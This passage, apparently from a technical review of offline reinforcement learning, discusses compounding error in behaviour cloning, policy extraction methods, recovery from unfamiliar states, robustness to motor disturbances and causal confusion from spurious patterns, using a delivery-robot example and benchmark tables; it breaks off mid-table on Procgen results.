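Doubling the episode length raises the total to about 18.8 mistakes, nearly four times as many. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain compounding error, the growth of mistakes with the square of the episode length. The worst-case bound of $e \times H^2$ is 10 for the original episode length.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reduces the growth with the DAgger algorithm. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Apart from a constant, this lowers the bound to $e \times H$, or 0.1 mistakes.

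The harm from those mistakes depends on whether the robot can recover. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound on the total extra cost is then $u \times e \times H$. If a bad turn wastes three steps, the bound is 0.3. If it sends the robot down the stairs and ruins all 100 steps, the bound is 10, the same as without correction.

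Offline, no expert is available to correct the robot, but the outlook for cloning is better than the square suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied how the shortfall depends on the number of demonstrations $n$ instead of taking the error rate as given. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the usual logarithmic loss gives

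$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \frac{H \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. This requires one policy that shares its parameters across all steps, as a neural network normally does. With a separate policy for each step, $H$ becomes $H^2$. For 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps and $\log|\Pi| = 10$, the two bounds are 1 and 100, ignoring constants. In experiments with Walker2d and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the shortfall once total rewards were on the same scale.

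The quadratic dependence on the horizon reappears for some experts that act randomly, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The parcel robot's logs are closer to this harder case because they mix several drivers. Foster, Block and Misra also think that behaviour cloning's instabilities and the benefits of expert correction are probably real in practice, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

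### Is the value function the main problem?

An offline reinforcement learning agent may earn a lower return because its value function is inaccurate, because its policy makes poor use of that function, or because the policy acts badly in the states it reaches when deployed. Most of the methods so far address the first problem. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tried to measure how much each problem matters.

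The experiments used methods that finish training the value function before extracting a policy from it, so the two stages could use different amounts of data. For each task and pair of methods, a grid showed the agent's scores for different combinations of these amounts. If scores rise mainly with the policy's data, policy learning is limiting performance, and if they rise mainly with the value function's data, value learning is. The grids took 15,488 training runs in eight environments, with eight runs per cell.

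The value functions came from IQL, from one-step learning of the behaviour policy's values, or, in tasks with variable goals, from a contrastive method that learns which states tend to follow which actions. The researchers compared three ways of extracting a policy:

- **Advantage-weighted regression (AWR)** is the weighted imitation that IQL uses.
- **DDPG+BC** adjusts the policy's action in the direction that raises the Q-function, with a cloning term as in TD3+BC.
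- **SfBC** samples several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value.

The table gives average scores over whole grids for some of the tasks.

| Task | Value method | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data | One-step | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
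| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large AntMaze, variable goals | Contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Large AntMaze, one goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large AntMaze, one goal | One-step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot arm with camera images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

On the Walker data, switching from AWR to DDPG+BC roughly doubles the score, while switching the value method hardly changes it. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method, counting scores within 5% of the best as equal. The main exception to the importance of extraction is the single-goal AntMaze, where the agent has to stitch together long routes from sparse rewards and no extraction method can make up for the weakness of the one-step values.

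Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weakness. First, it averages recorded actions, so its choices stay inside their convex hull, while DDPG+BC can move somewhat beyond it. Second, its exponential weights let a few examples dominate, which made AWR overfit severely on a small AntMaze dataset. One example with weight $e^{10}$ counts as much as about 3,000 with weight $e^{2}$. Third, all the weights are positive, so AWR makes every recorded action more likely, including the bad ones. If no state occurs twice, a flexible network can memorise every recorded action, which amounts to behavioural cloning.

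Some later work supports this diagnosis. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) also finds that weighted imitation produces very uneven gradients within a batch. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) calculates how errors in the estimated advantage distort AWR's updates. If the errors have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the weights are $e^{A/\tau}$, the average update is too large by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/(2\tau^2)}$, which is 1.6 when $\sigma = \tau$ and 7.4 when $\sigma = 2\tau$. The calculation leaves out the upper limit that many implementations place on the weights.

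But Park and colleagues' advice to always prefer DDPG+BC is too strong. They tested only continuous actions and tuned the extraction setting for each cell using its test performance, which a company with only logs cannot do. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for robots that repeatedly collect a batch of experience and retrain on it. Training the policy to maximise the Q-function did worse than keeping the policy and Q-function separate, probably because each new batch shifted the distribution of actions. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) still uses AWR, precisely because AWR keeps the policy inside the convex hull of the actions in the data.

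### Policy errors in familiar and unfamiliar states

To study the third source of loss, Park and colleagues compared each policy's actions with those of an expert policy $\pi^*$:

$$\text{policy error} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\Big[\big(\pi(s) - \pi^{*}(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

They measured this error over three distributions $d$: the training states, states from a held-out 5% of the recorded runs, and the states the agent visited when acting. They trained IQL agents offline on six tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a simulated hand, then let the agents continue learning online.

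In many of the tasks, performance improved while the errors on training and held-out states stayed flat. Only the error on states the agent itself reached fell, and it predicted performance best of the three. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about the best policy they can on familiar states, and that behaviour in new states often determines how well the agent performs.

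However, a flat error is not necessarily low. The agents may have kept making mistakes on recorded states that online training did not correct because they no longer went there. The agent's own states also include familiar ones that it visits more often than the behaviour policy did. And if passing a pillar on the left is as good as passing it on the right, this measure counts an equally good choice as a large error.

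In a second, more direct experiment, Park and colleagues trained two behavioural cloners on the same AntMaze data and changed only how the robot's position entered the network. One received the robot's two coordinates, and the other received 64 numbers, each of which changes smoothly as the robot passes a particular line on the map. Both inputs contain the same information, and the cloners had nearly identical errors on training and held-out states. But the second made smaller errors in the states it visited and performed much better. Neither cloner had a value function, so better values can't explain the difference, and testing on held-out data would not have revealed it.

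### Broader data and corrections during use

If the company can still choose how to collect its logs, it can make them cover more of the relevant states. Park and colleagues recorded expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions, in AntMaze and in a task where a simulated hand turns a pen. More noise made the recorded behaviour worse but spread it over more states, and agents trained on the noisier data generally performed better. This suggests that the parcel robot would probably learn more from logs in which drivers sometimes drift off course and recover than from a year of flawless runs. The extra coverage matters most near the states that a good policy will visit.

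When the dataset is already fixed, the agent can use its value function to correct the policy in the states it actually meets. The simpler of two methods that Park and colleagues propose, on-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX), adjusts each action just before the agent takes it:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

If the policy chooses a speed of 0.2 and the estimated value rises by 0.5 per unit of speed, then with $\beta = 0.3$ the robot drives at 0.35 instead. The other method, test-time training (TTT), changes the policy's weights over repeated episodes. It maximises the Q-function on both recorded and newly visited states, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Both methods keep the Q-function fixed, so neither learns from new rewards, though TTT does need new experience.

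Both methods improved on IQL in many of the eight tasks that Park and colleagues tested, often by a wide margin. But the IQL policies were extracted with AWR, so some of the gain may come from replacing a weak extraction method rather than from better behaviour in new states. The step size $\beta$ for OPEX ranged from 0.0003 on the kitchen task to 1 on the exploratory data, and a poor choice could make performance worse.

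OPEX relies on the slope of the Q-function in states where no data constrain it. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) tested a similar correction with a separately trained Q-function. The corrected policy beat the unmodified one in 3 of 12 cases and did much worse in 7. On robots like Hopper, the slope could point away from the data, and the robot fell over early. The correction worked better on HalfCheetah, whose episodes don't end early. The value function may therefore be good enough to train a policy on recorded states but unreliable elsewhere.

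### Steering back to familiar states

An agent that can't be sure how to act in an unfamiliar state might at least try to leave it. One approach changes the values so that familiar states look better. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) extends CQL's penalty from actions to states. It trains several models to predict the next state, treats strong disagreement between them as a sign that a state is unfamiliar, and lowers the values there. This discourages the agent from entering the kitchen corner. But an agent already in the corner must also know which action leads out, and the dataset has no steps from there for it to learn from.

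Jiang, Yao and Tan, in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), train the way back explicitly. Their method, out-of-sample state recovery (OSR), works in three steps:

1. It adds a little random noise to a recorded state $s$, producing a nearby state $\hat{s}$ that is probably not in the data.
2. It trains an inverse dynamics model, which takes two states and predicts the action that leads from one to the other. The second state is the recorded next state $s'$.
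3. It trains the policy in $\hat{s}$ to match the model's predicted action for reaching $s'$, alongside the usual CQL objective.

The noisy examples can have the wrong action labels. If the robot drove straight down the middle of a corridor and the noise shifts its recorded position 10 cm to the left, the training label is still "straight ahead", although the right correction is a slight turn. The model can infer some of that turn from other examples, but nobody has checked that the action it predicts leads from $\hat{s}$ to $s'$.

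Jiang and colleagues tested recovery by disturbing the robots with random actions for 20 steps. They compared OSR with CQL and with state deviation correction (SDC), an earlier method that predicts future states. The table averages the scores for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

| Method | Undisturbed | After 20 disturbed steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CQL | 91 | 50 |
| SDC | 107 | 89 |
| OSR | 107 | 103 |

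The random actions had a magnitude of only 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1. Noise that small should barely change a robot's movement if it is added to the robot's own actions, so CQL's large loss is hard to interpret.

OSR tries to return to any familiar state, even a bad one. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, favour valuable states instead. Their method, SCAS, trains a model $M$ that predicts the next state, and adds this penalty to the policy's objective:

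$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,s') \sim \mathcal{D},\; \hat{s}}\Big[e^{\alpha\,(V(s') - V(s))}\, \big\|M(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s})) - s'\big\|^2\Big]$$

The policy should choose an action that leads from the noisy state to the recorded next state, with more weight on next states that have higher values. With $\alpha = 5$, a next state with a value of 0.81 gets four times the weight of one with a value of 0.53. The penalty also discourages unrecorded actions in familiar states. When Mao and colleagues removed the CQL term from SDC and OSR, the value estimates of both methods diverged, while those of SCAS stayed close to the agent's actual returns.

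SCAS averaged 68 points on 12 locomotion datasets and IQL averaged 60, but over 90% of the difference came from the Hopper datasets. On AntMaze, SCAS averaged 68 and IQL 65. The comparison with OSR is unreliable because OSR scored 42 on one Hopper dataset in these tests and 97 in its original paper.

In a separate test, Mao and colleagues added noise of magnitude 0.5 to up to 40 actions per episode. SCAS, trained only offline, outperformed TD3+BC, CQL and SDC at every level of disturbance on the four datasets they tried, and its performance fell less. But both SCAS and OSR train the agent only in states a short distance from the data, so they can prepare the robot for a slightly crooked approach to a door but not for a large room that no run ever entered.

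### Is caution incompatible with robustness to disturbed actions?

A worn motor that carries out commands inaccurately can also push a robot into unfamiliar states. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, argue that conservative offline training is incompatible with robustness to such disturbances. If a motor delivers only 70% of the commanded force, a robot that needs a force of 0.6 must command about 0.86. But the command in the logs is 0.6, and a cloning penalty pulls the policy back towards it.

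They used TD3+BC to train policies for three simulated robots on expert data, then continued training online without the cloning penalty. During some of the online episodes, they scaled each part of the robot's action up or down by as much as 30%, or 50% for Ant, a four-legged robot. They used a search procedure to choose the disturbances that most harmed the offline policy. The table shows scores without disturbance, with random disturbances and with these targeted ones.

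| Robot | Disturbance in the test | Offline only | Online training, undisturbed | Online training, targeted disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | None | 111 | 89 | 84 |
| Hopper | Random | 63 | 79 | 89 |
| Hopper | Targeted | 14 | 17 | 84 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 97 | 93 | 90 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 75 | 73 | 74 |
| HalfCheetah | Targeted | 12 | 41 | 55 |
| Ant | None | 120 | 128 | 130 |
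| Ant | Random | 87 | 103 | 100 |
| Ant | Targeted | −21 | 33 | 92 |

Training with disturbances clearly improves performance under targeted disturbances, but it lowers the undisturbed score on Hopper by about a quarter. The drop was smaller when disturbances became more frequent only as the policy improved. After three million steps, the Hopper policy scored 98 without disturbances and 82 with targeted ones.

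These results show that offline policies trained on undisturbed expert data can be fragile. They don't show that caution is the cause, because the online stage removed the cloning penalty and added new experience at the same time. In an additional experiment, Ayabe and colleagues kept the penalty while training with disturbances. The policies improved more slowly than without it and ended only slightly worse. When the Hopper policy trained online with neither the penalty nor disturbances, it became barely more robust to targeted disturbances. Experience of the disturbances therefore seems to matter much more than the absence of caution.

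Ayabe and colleagues prove that a policy kept close to the recorded behaviour can't generally learn to compensate if compensating requires moving away from that behaviour. They acknowledge that offline training may still produce robust policies if the data already contain the necessary actions. Expert data are an unfavourable test of this, because an expert with working motors rarely needs to compensate.

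The targeted tests also put the offline policies at a disadvantage, because the researchers searched for the disturbances that most harmed those policies, not the retrained ones. When they instead recalculated the disturbance at every step, still targeting the offline policy, the offline policy for Ant scored 72. The version trained for three million steps on fixed targeted disturbances scored 50, while a version trained on disturbances recalculated at every step scored 97. The gain in robustness therefore depended on the kind of disturbance used in training.

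The success of SCAS under noisy actions is evidence against a general incompatibility, but it doesn't show what would happen with the worn motor. Brief noise moves the robot into an unfamiliar state and then stops, so the old way of driving works again once the robot is back on course. A motor that stays weak for a whole episode changes the result of every action, so the robot is in a new environment in the sense of a contextual MDP. It would have to compensate without information about which motor is weak, unless it could infer this from a memory of its recent actions and their results.

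## How do accidental patterns in the data end up in the policy?

An offline agent can fail even when it has plenty of data, accurate values and only familiar inputs. Suppose the parcel robot must decide whether to brake at a crossing, and braking is right half the time. A warning lamp on the wall matches the right choice in 95% of the records, and a blurred camera view of the obstacle matches it in 90%. The two signals err independently, given the right choice. The reward is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. The test drivers who recorded the data tossed a coin to decide whether to brake, so the logs are an unbiased record of how each action turns out.

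The lamp and the view of the obstacle disagree in 14% of the records. This is made up of 9.5% where the lamp is right and 4.5% where the view is right. Always following the lamp is therefore the most accurate rule on the data, with 95% accuracy, compared with 90% for following the view.

In a second building, the lamp is wired the other way round, so the lamp rule scores only 5%, while the obstacle rule still scores 90%.

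More data from the first building wouldn't help. In a million records, even the rarest case, in which both signals are wrong, occurs about 5,000 times. The robot can learn the exact value of each action in the first building, and although the second building is a new environment, the robot meets no actions or combinations of signals there that it hasn't already seen. Pessimism can remove correlations that arise by chance in small samples, but this correlation is a real feature of the first building.

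The lamp is a spurious pattern, a regularity that predicts good actions in the dataset but doesn't hold where the robot works. Following the view instead is safe, but gives five points less return on the dataset. On average, following the view is better if the chance of a reversed lamp is above 1 in 18.

### Habits that make a cue predictive

An agent can also create a spurious pattern through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* calls this policy confounding and illustrates it with a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end is the right one. It can remember the signal but can't see it again. Once the agent has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can infer the colour from its location, so it can forget the signal without losing any return.

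To test this, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. Agents that relied on location then went to the wrong goal. The formal definition compares two rewards. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent uses, here its location. Policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\text{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

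or if the same mismatch occurs in the predicted next state. The left side covers only the states that the policy visits. On the right, "do" means placing the agent at that location by intervention, whatever signal it saw earlier. At the green goal, the left side is always +1, but the right side can be +1 or −1. The gap here is an unseen state, a familiar location combined with the other signal.

The experiments compared PPO and DQN in three grid worlds. PPO trains only on experience from its current policy, while DQN also reuses older experience from a buffer. PPO's return in the altered worlds rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on one path. DQN stayed optimal with a buffer of 100,000 steps but got worse in the icy maze with a buffer of 10,000. Making the small-buffer agent act at random 10% of the time prevented this decline. Random actions also prevented PPO's decline in the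 maze, but not in another grid world.

All these agents learned online. In offline learning, the dataset replaces the buffer, so logs from a single skilled policy should carry the same risk as the small buffer. This would fit Park and colleagues' finding that agents trained on noisier expert data generally performed better.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studied whether a different training signal could weaken such habits. In one task, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. If it chooses the best action 90% of the time, it has the key in 99.9% of its visits to the cell beside the door. Moving towards the door from there is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on these raw values encourages the move in the common case and has no effect in the rare one, so nothing discourages the agent from trying the door without the key.

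The advantage subtracts the average value at that location, which changes the two numbers to 0.006 and −0.994. The rare failure now has far more influence than the common success. Agents trained on advantages did well in the original and altered versions of all three grid worlds, while agents trained on raw values did badly in the altered ones. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most PPO implementations do, removed the benefit.

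This remedy has limited use offline. It can increase the influence of a rare case but can't supply a missing one. Suau's theorem also assumes that the values come at least partly from actual returns. Most offline methods rely on a Q-network, and a Q-network that ignores the key would give the move the same value with or without the key.

### Causes that the logs leave out

Sometimes two parts of the state are correlated because both depend on something unrecorded. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic don't affect each other, but both vary with the daily cycle of sun and human activity. A car that has learned to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road may fail when a big event brings heavy traffic at night.

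A hidden cause can also link a recorded action to its result, and the drivers in the lamp example tossed a coin to rule this out. Suppose a short cut leads through a door that is open 30% of the time. The drivers could see whether the door was open, but the robot's camera can't show this. The drivers took the short cut whenever the door was open, for a reward of 1, and otherwise took the long way round, for a reward of 0.8. A robot that drives up to a closed door gets a reward of 0.

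In the logs, the short cut always earns 1, so the robot chooses it every time and earns 0.3 on average. This happens even though the building is the same and both actions are well recorded. The logs correctly give the average reward when drivers chose the short cut, $\mathbb{E}[r \mid a] = 1$, but the robot needs the average reward when the choice doesn't depend on the door, $\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{do}(a)] = 0.3$.

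*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes the same problem in the video game Pong. A skilled player hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner trained on recordings with the opponent masked out will overrate centre shots.

### Preferences that leak into a world model

Some offline agents plan with a learned world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The habits of whoever recorded the data can distort this model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car recorded on rainy days. The wipers are on when the car slows down, so the model learns that switching on the wipers causes deceleration, and an agent planning with it might switch them on to try to stop the car.

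*BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this influence from accidental patterns in the recording environment, such as red blocks that always lie on the left of a table. The paper argues that the two together help explain why a world model can predict recorded steps accurately and still produce bad plans.

### Why one dataset may not settle the matter

Zhu and colleagues show what happens in a linear model when a cue follows a cause closely. Suppose the deceleration is twice the brake pressure $b$, and in every record the wiper setting $w$ happens to equal $b$. Then for any number $\lambda$, the prediction

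$$(2 - \lambda)\,b + \lambda\,w$$

fits the data perfectly. Training methods often break such ties by preferring small weights. This preference selects $\lambda = 1$, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2 + 0^2$. On a dry day with the wipers off, the model then predicts half the true deceleration.

A better algorithm can't remove the ambiguity, because the records would be identical whether only the brakes slow the car or only the wipers do. Any algorithm must therefore treat the two cases alike. If it chooses the brakes with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ in the first case and $1 - p$ in the second, so its probability of being right in the worse case is at most $1/2$.

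If the wipers and brakes sometimes vary separately, enough data can show which one matters. The lamp is harder to deal with because the lamp rule has the highest return in the first building, even if the robot knows every probability there exactly. This is true even though the lamp often disagrees with the view of the obstacle. So any remedy has to add an assumption or information from outside the dataset.

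### Removing inputs from the world model

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, FOCUS, removes unnecessary inputs from a world model's predictions. It tests whether the next value of a variable, such as speed, still depends on the wipers once the other inputs are known. If not, FOCUS removes the wipers from that prediction. Because later events can't cause earlier ones, FOCUS needs fewer tests and can determine the direction of each causal link. On two benchmarks, FOCUS recovered the causal structure accurately and outperformed ordinary world models.

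FOCUS works only if the real causes are in the data and vary separately from the cues. If an unrecorded wet road also slows the car, the wipers remain informative even when the brake pressure is known, so the test would keep them. It would also keep the lamp, because the lamp provides information missing from a blurred view.

BECAUSE, the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, works with learned features instead of the raw inputs. It writes the probability of the next state as

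$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \phi(s,a)^{\top} M\, \mu(s')$$

$\phi$ describes the current state and action, $\mu$ describes the next state, and each entry of the matrix $M$ links one feature of $\phi$ to one of $\mu$. Training alternates between fitting the features and using statistical tests to remove unsupported links. It also reweights the links found in different batches to offset the recorder's preferences. During planning, BECAUSE lowers the value of actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

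Lin and colleagues tested it on 18 tasks, half of them in altered environments. The tasks involved lifting a block, unlocking doors with a key, and driving among pedestrians. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Version | Original environments | Altered environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BECAUSE | 73 | 43 |
| All links kept | 58 | 33 |
| No caution in planning | 64 | 32 |
| Links estimated once from all the data | 39 | 25 |

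Removing links raises success by 15 points in the original environments and by 10 points in the altered ones. BECAUSE keeps 59% of its original success rate in the altered environments, and the version with all links keeps 57%. The method therefore seems to improve the world model in general, and these averages give little evidence that it specifically removes spurious patterns. Only the block-lifting task tests this directly, by changing the relation between colour and position, while the other two tasks change the number of doors or pedestrians.

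In a separate, more direct test of spurious patterns, Lin and colleagues increased the number of hidden influences up to eightfold, and BECAUSE's lead over MOPO, a cautious world-model method without causal structure, grew. Data quality also matters. In a version of the door task with camera images, BECAUSE succeeded in 74% of attempts in altered environments after training on expert data, compared with 17% for the better of two other methods. After training on random behaviour, the figures were 6% and 5%.

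BECAUSE assumes that the matrix $M$ is the same in training and test environments. Rewiring the lamp would break this assumption by reversing the link between the lamp and the right choice.

### Editing the recorded observations

If a designer knows that a change to the input shouldn't affect the right action, adding copies of the data with that change can teach the agent to ignore it. *Reward-Preserving Counterfactual State Editing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) proposes the Counterfactual State Editing Transformer (CSET), a method meant to find such changes automatically. CSET builds on the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from a desired return and earlier states and actions.

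CSET first trains a model of the reward. A second model then proposes small edits to recorded observations, and CSET accepts an edit only if the predicted reward still matches the recorded reward. The recorded action stays the same, and CSET doesn't generate a next state for the edited observation. Training also steers the network's attention towards the inputs that the action should directly depend on.

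The researchers tested CSET by adding features to the data that were related to good actions in training but not at deployment. Competing methods' performance fell substantially, in some cases by more than half, while CSET's stayed close to its original level. CSET also outperformed related transformer methods on standard robot and recommendation tasks.

The test favours a method that looks for cues the reward model can ignore. CSET assumes that the reward model has already learned to rely on the real causes, although that model trains on the same data. An accurate reward model for the crossing would use the lamp. When both signals call for braking, the predicted reward for braking is 0.99, and changing the lamp alone lowers it to 0.32. CSET would therefore reject the edit that could teach the robot to ignore the lamp.

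### Putting a lower bound on values

For hidden causes that affect both actions and results, Li and colleagues replace the usual value estimate with a lower bound. In the logs, let $P(a \mid s)$ be the frequency of action $a$ in state $s$, $\tilde{r}$ the average reward and $\tilde{T}$ the distribution of next states. Let $r_{\min}$ be the lowest possible reward. The causal Bellman equation is

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big[\tilde{r}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tilde{T}} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big] + \big(1 - P(a \mid s)\big)\Big[r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

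The first part covers the cases where the demonstrator (the recorded player or driver) chose $a$, so the data include what happened next. The second part covers the cases where the demonstrator did not choose $a$. A hidden cause may have made $a$ a bad choice in those cases, so this part assumes the lowest reward and the worst next state.

If the door is open 30% of the time, the bound is $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$ for the short cut and $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ for the long way. The robot now takes the long way and earns 0.8. But if the door is open 60% of the time, the bounds are 0.6 and 0.32, so the robot takes the short cut and earns 0.6, although the long way would still earn 0.8. The bound guarantees a minimum return, but it favours actions that the drivers chose often.

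The bound can also become very loose in long tasks. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the demonstrator takes the best action 90% of the time. If there is also a dead-end state worth 0, the bound on the value of following the best actions is about 8, while the true value is 100.

Li and colleagues built the equation into an algorithm called Causal-DQN and tested it on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, but the learner saw it with parts masked. The table compares Causal-DQN with ordinary DQN trained on the same kind of data. In the last row, 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's level.

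| Game | Demonstrator | DQN | Causal-DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 219 | 1 | 131 |
| Boxing | 89 | −10 | 72 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Average over 12 games | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The gain is large, but the handling of hidden causes may not explain all of it. The DQN agents had no penalty like CQL's to stop them from overrating unrecorded actions, while Causal-DQN lowers the value of every action that the demonstrator didn't take, so some of its advantage may come from ordinary pessimism. The masked areas also weren't essential for winning, so a good policy was possible without seeing them. The demonstrator kept supplying new play throughout training, so the agents didn't learn from a fixed dataset.

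Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to fixed datasets and continuous actions. The probability of any exact continuous action is zero, so they train a classifier $D(s,a)$ to recognise actions like those in the data. They also replace the search for the worst next state with the lowest estimate from several Q-functions:

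$$Q(s,a) = D(s,a)\,\bar{Q}(s,a) + \big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\min_i Q_i(s,a)$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the average estimate. They used 25 tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves cubes, handles objects or solves puzzles. The recorded expert knew the exact positions of the objects, but the learner saw only small images. Average success rose from about 29% with the original algorithm to 35%, and about half of the gain came from the tasks with a single cube.

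The guarantee doesn't apply to this practical version. All the Q-functions train on the same recorded rewards, so in the door example each would learn a value of 1 for the short cut, and the lowest estimate would also be 1. The method is closer to the earlier use of disagreement between Q-functions to measure uncertainty.

The original bound has its own strong assumption, that the hidden cause is redrawn at every step. But a locked door usually stays locked, and an opponent in Pong doesn't jump to a random position in each frame. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a related equation for agents with changing goals and makes the same assumption.

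Sometimes the logs contain a stand-in for the hidden cause. Suppose they show whether the caretaker, who unlocks the door, was on duty. With this recorded variable $z$, one can estimate the effect of an action as

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{do}(a)] = \sum_z P(z)\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid a, z]$$

The formula is valid only if no hidden influence remains once $z$ is known, and it needs records of both routes for each value of $z$. If the drivers never tried the short cut while the caretaker was away, one term is missing. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a similar adjustment on three single-step problems, where it outperformed standard learning at every strength of hidden influence. But only the adjusted policy had access to the stand-in, so part of its advantage may come from the extra information.

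### Telling the agent what might change

None of these bounds or adjustments would help at the crossing, where the coin tosses already rule out a hidden influence on the drivers' choices. The robot needs to know that the lamp's wiring may differ elsewhere. Ding and colleagues include this kind of information in the objective. For a hidden cause with distribution $P^c$ in training, they choose the policy with the best worst-case value:

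$$\max_{\pi}\; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^c)} V^{\pi,P}(s)$$

The set $\mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^c)$ contains all distributions within distance $\sigma$ of the original. In the traffic example, the agent would prepare for busy nights and quiet days. Ordinary robust methods allow small changes to the transition probabilities in every direction, which can make an agent too cautious in some respects and still leave it unprepared for a busy night.

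Ding and colleagues prove that if the hidden cause can shift by more than half in total variation, then in some $T$-step problems their policy earns at least $T/8$ more than an ordinary robust policy in the worst case. Over 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, that is 12.5 points out of a possible 100. Their practical algorithm also outperformed the alternatives on eight driving and robot-arm tasks, though the work isn't specifically about offline learning.

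If the robot has to prepare for both ways of wiring the lamp, the obstacle rule is better because its worst-case score is 90%, compared with 5% for the lamp rule. A designer could get the same result by giving 19 times as much weight to the records in which the lamp was wrong. The lamp would then match the right choice half the time and no longer help the robot choose. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) studies whether an agent can benefit from choosing its own training records. At the crossing, the agent would have to choose carefully, because training only on the records in which the signals disagree would still favour the lamp, which is right in two-thirds of them.

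Logs from the second building would make a designer's warning unnecessary. If the company pooled equal amounts of data from both buildings, the lamp would match the right choice in half of the records, and the view would match it in 90%. A robot that couldn't tell the buildings apart would earn the highest return on the data by following the view.

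## How well do offline agents perform in environments they were not trained on?

Logs from many different buildings should make a cue like the lamp less useful, because it won't mean the same thing everywhere. Mediratta and colleagues tested how well agents trained on logs from many environments cope with new ones. They used two benchmarks:

- **Procgen** has 16 video games. In each game, an online agent trained with PPO supplied recordings from 200 levels. The offline agents then played 100 new levels, which differ in layout, appearance and dynamics but keep the same rule for rewards.
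- **WebShop** is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. Each task is a written instruction, such as to find an easy-to-use blue electric foot grinder for less than $50. The agents learned from 398 instructions and then had to follow 500 new ones. The shop works the same way each time, but the instruction changes which purchase earns a reward.

The Procgen experiments compared behavioural cloning, BCQ, CQL, IQL and two methods based on transformers, which are networks that read a sequence of inputs. The behavioural cloning transformer (BCT) copies recorded actions but also sees what happened earlier in the episode. The Decision Transformer also receives a desired return.

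### Scores on new Procgen levels

The expert dataset for each game contains a million steps from PPO's final policy. The mixed dataset is the same size, but half of it comes from an earlier version of the policy that earned half as much reward. Each figure in the table is a score as a percentage of the recorded expert's average return in the same game, averaged over the 16 games.

| Method | Expert data, training levels | Expert data, new levels | Mixed data, training levels | Mixed data, new levels |
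| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 92 | 64 | 79 | 57 |
| BCT | 79 | 45 | 64 | 43 |
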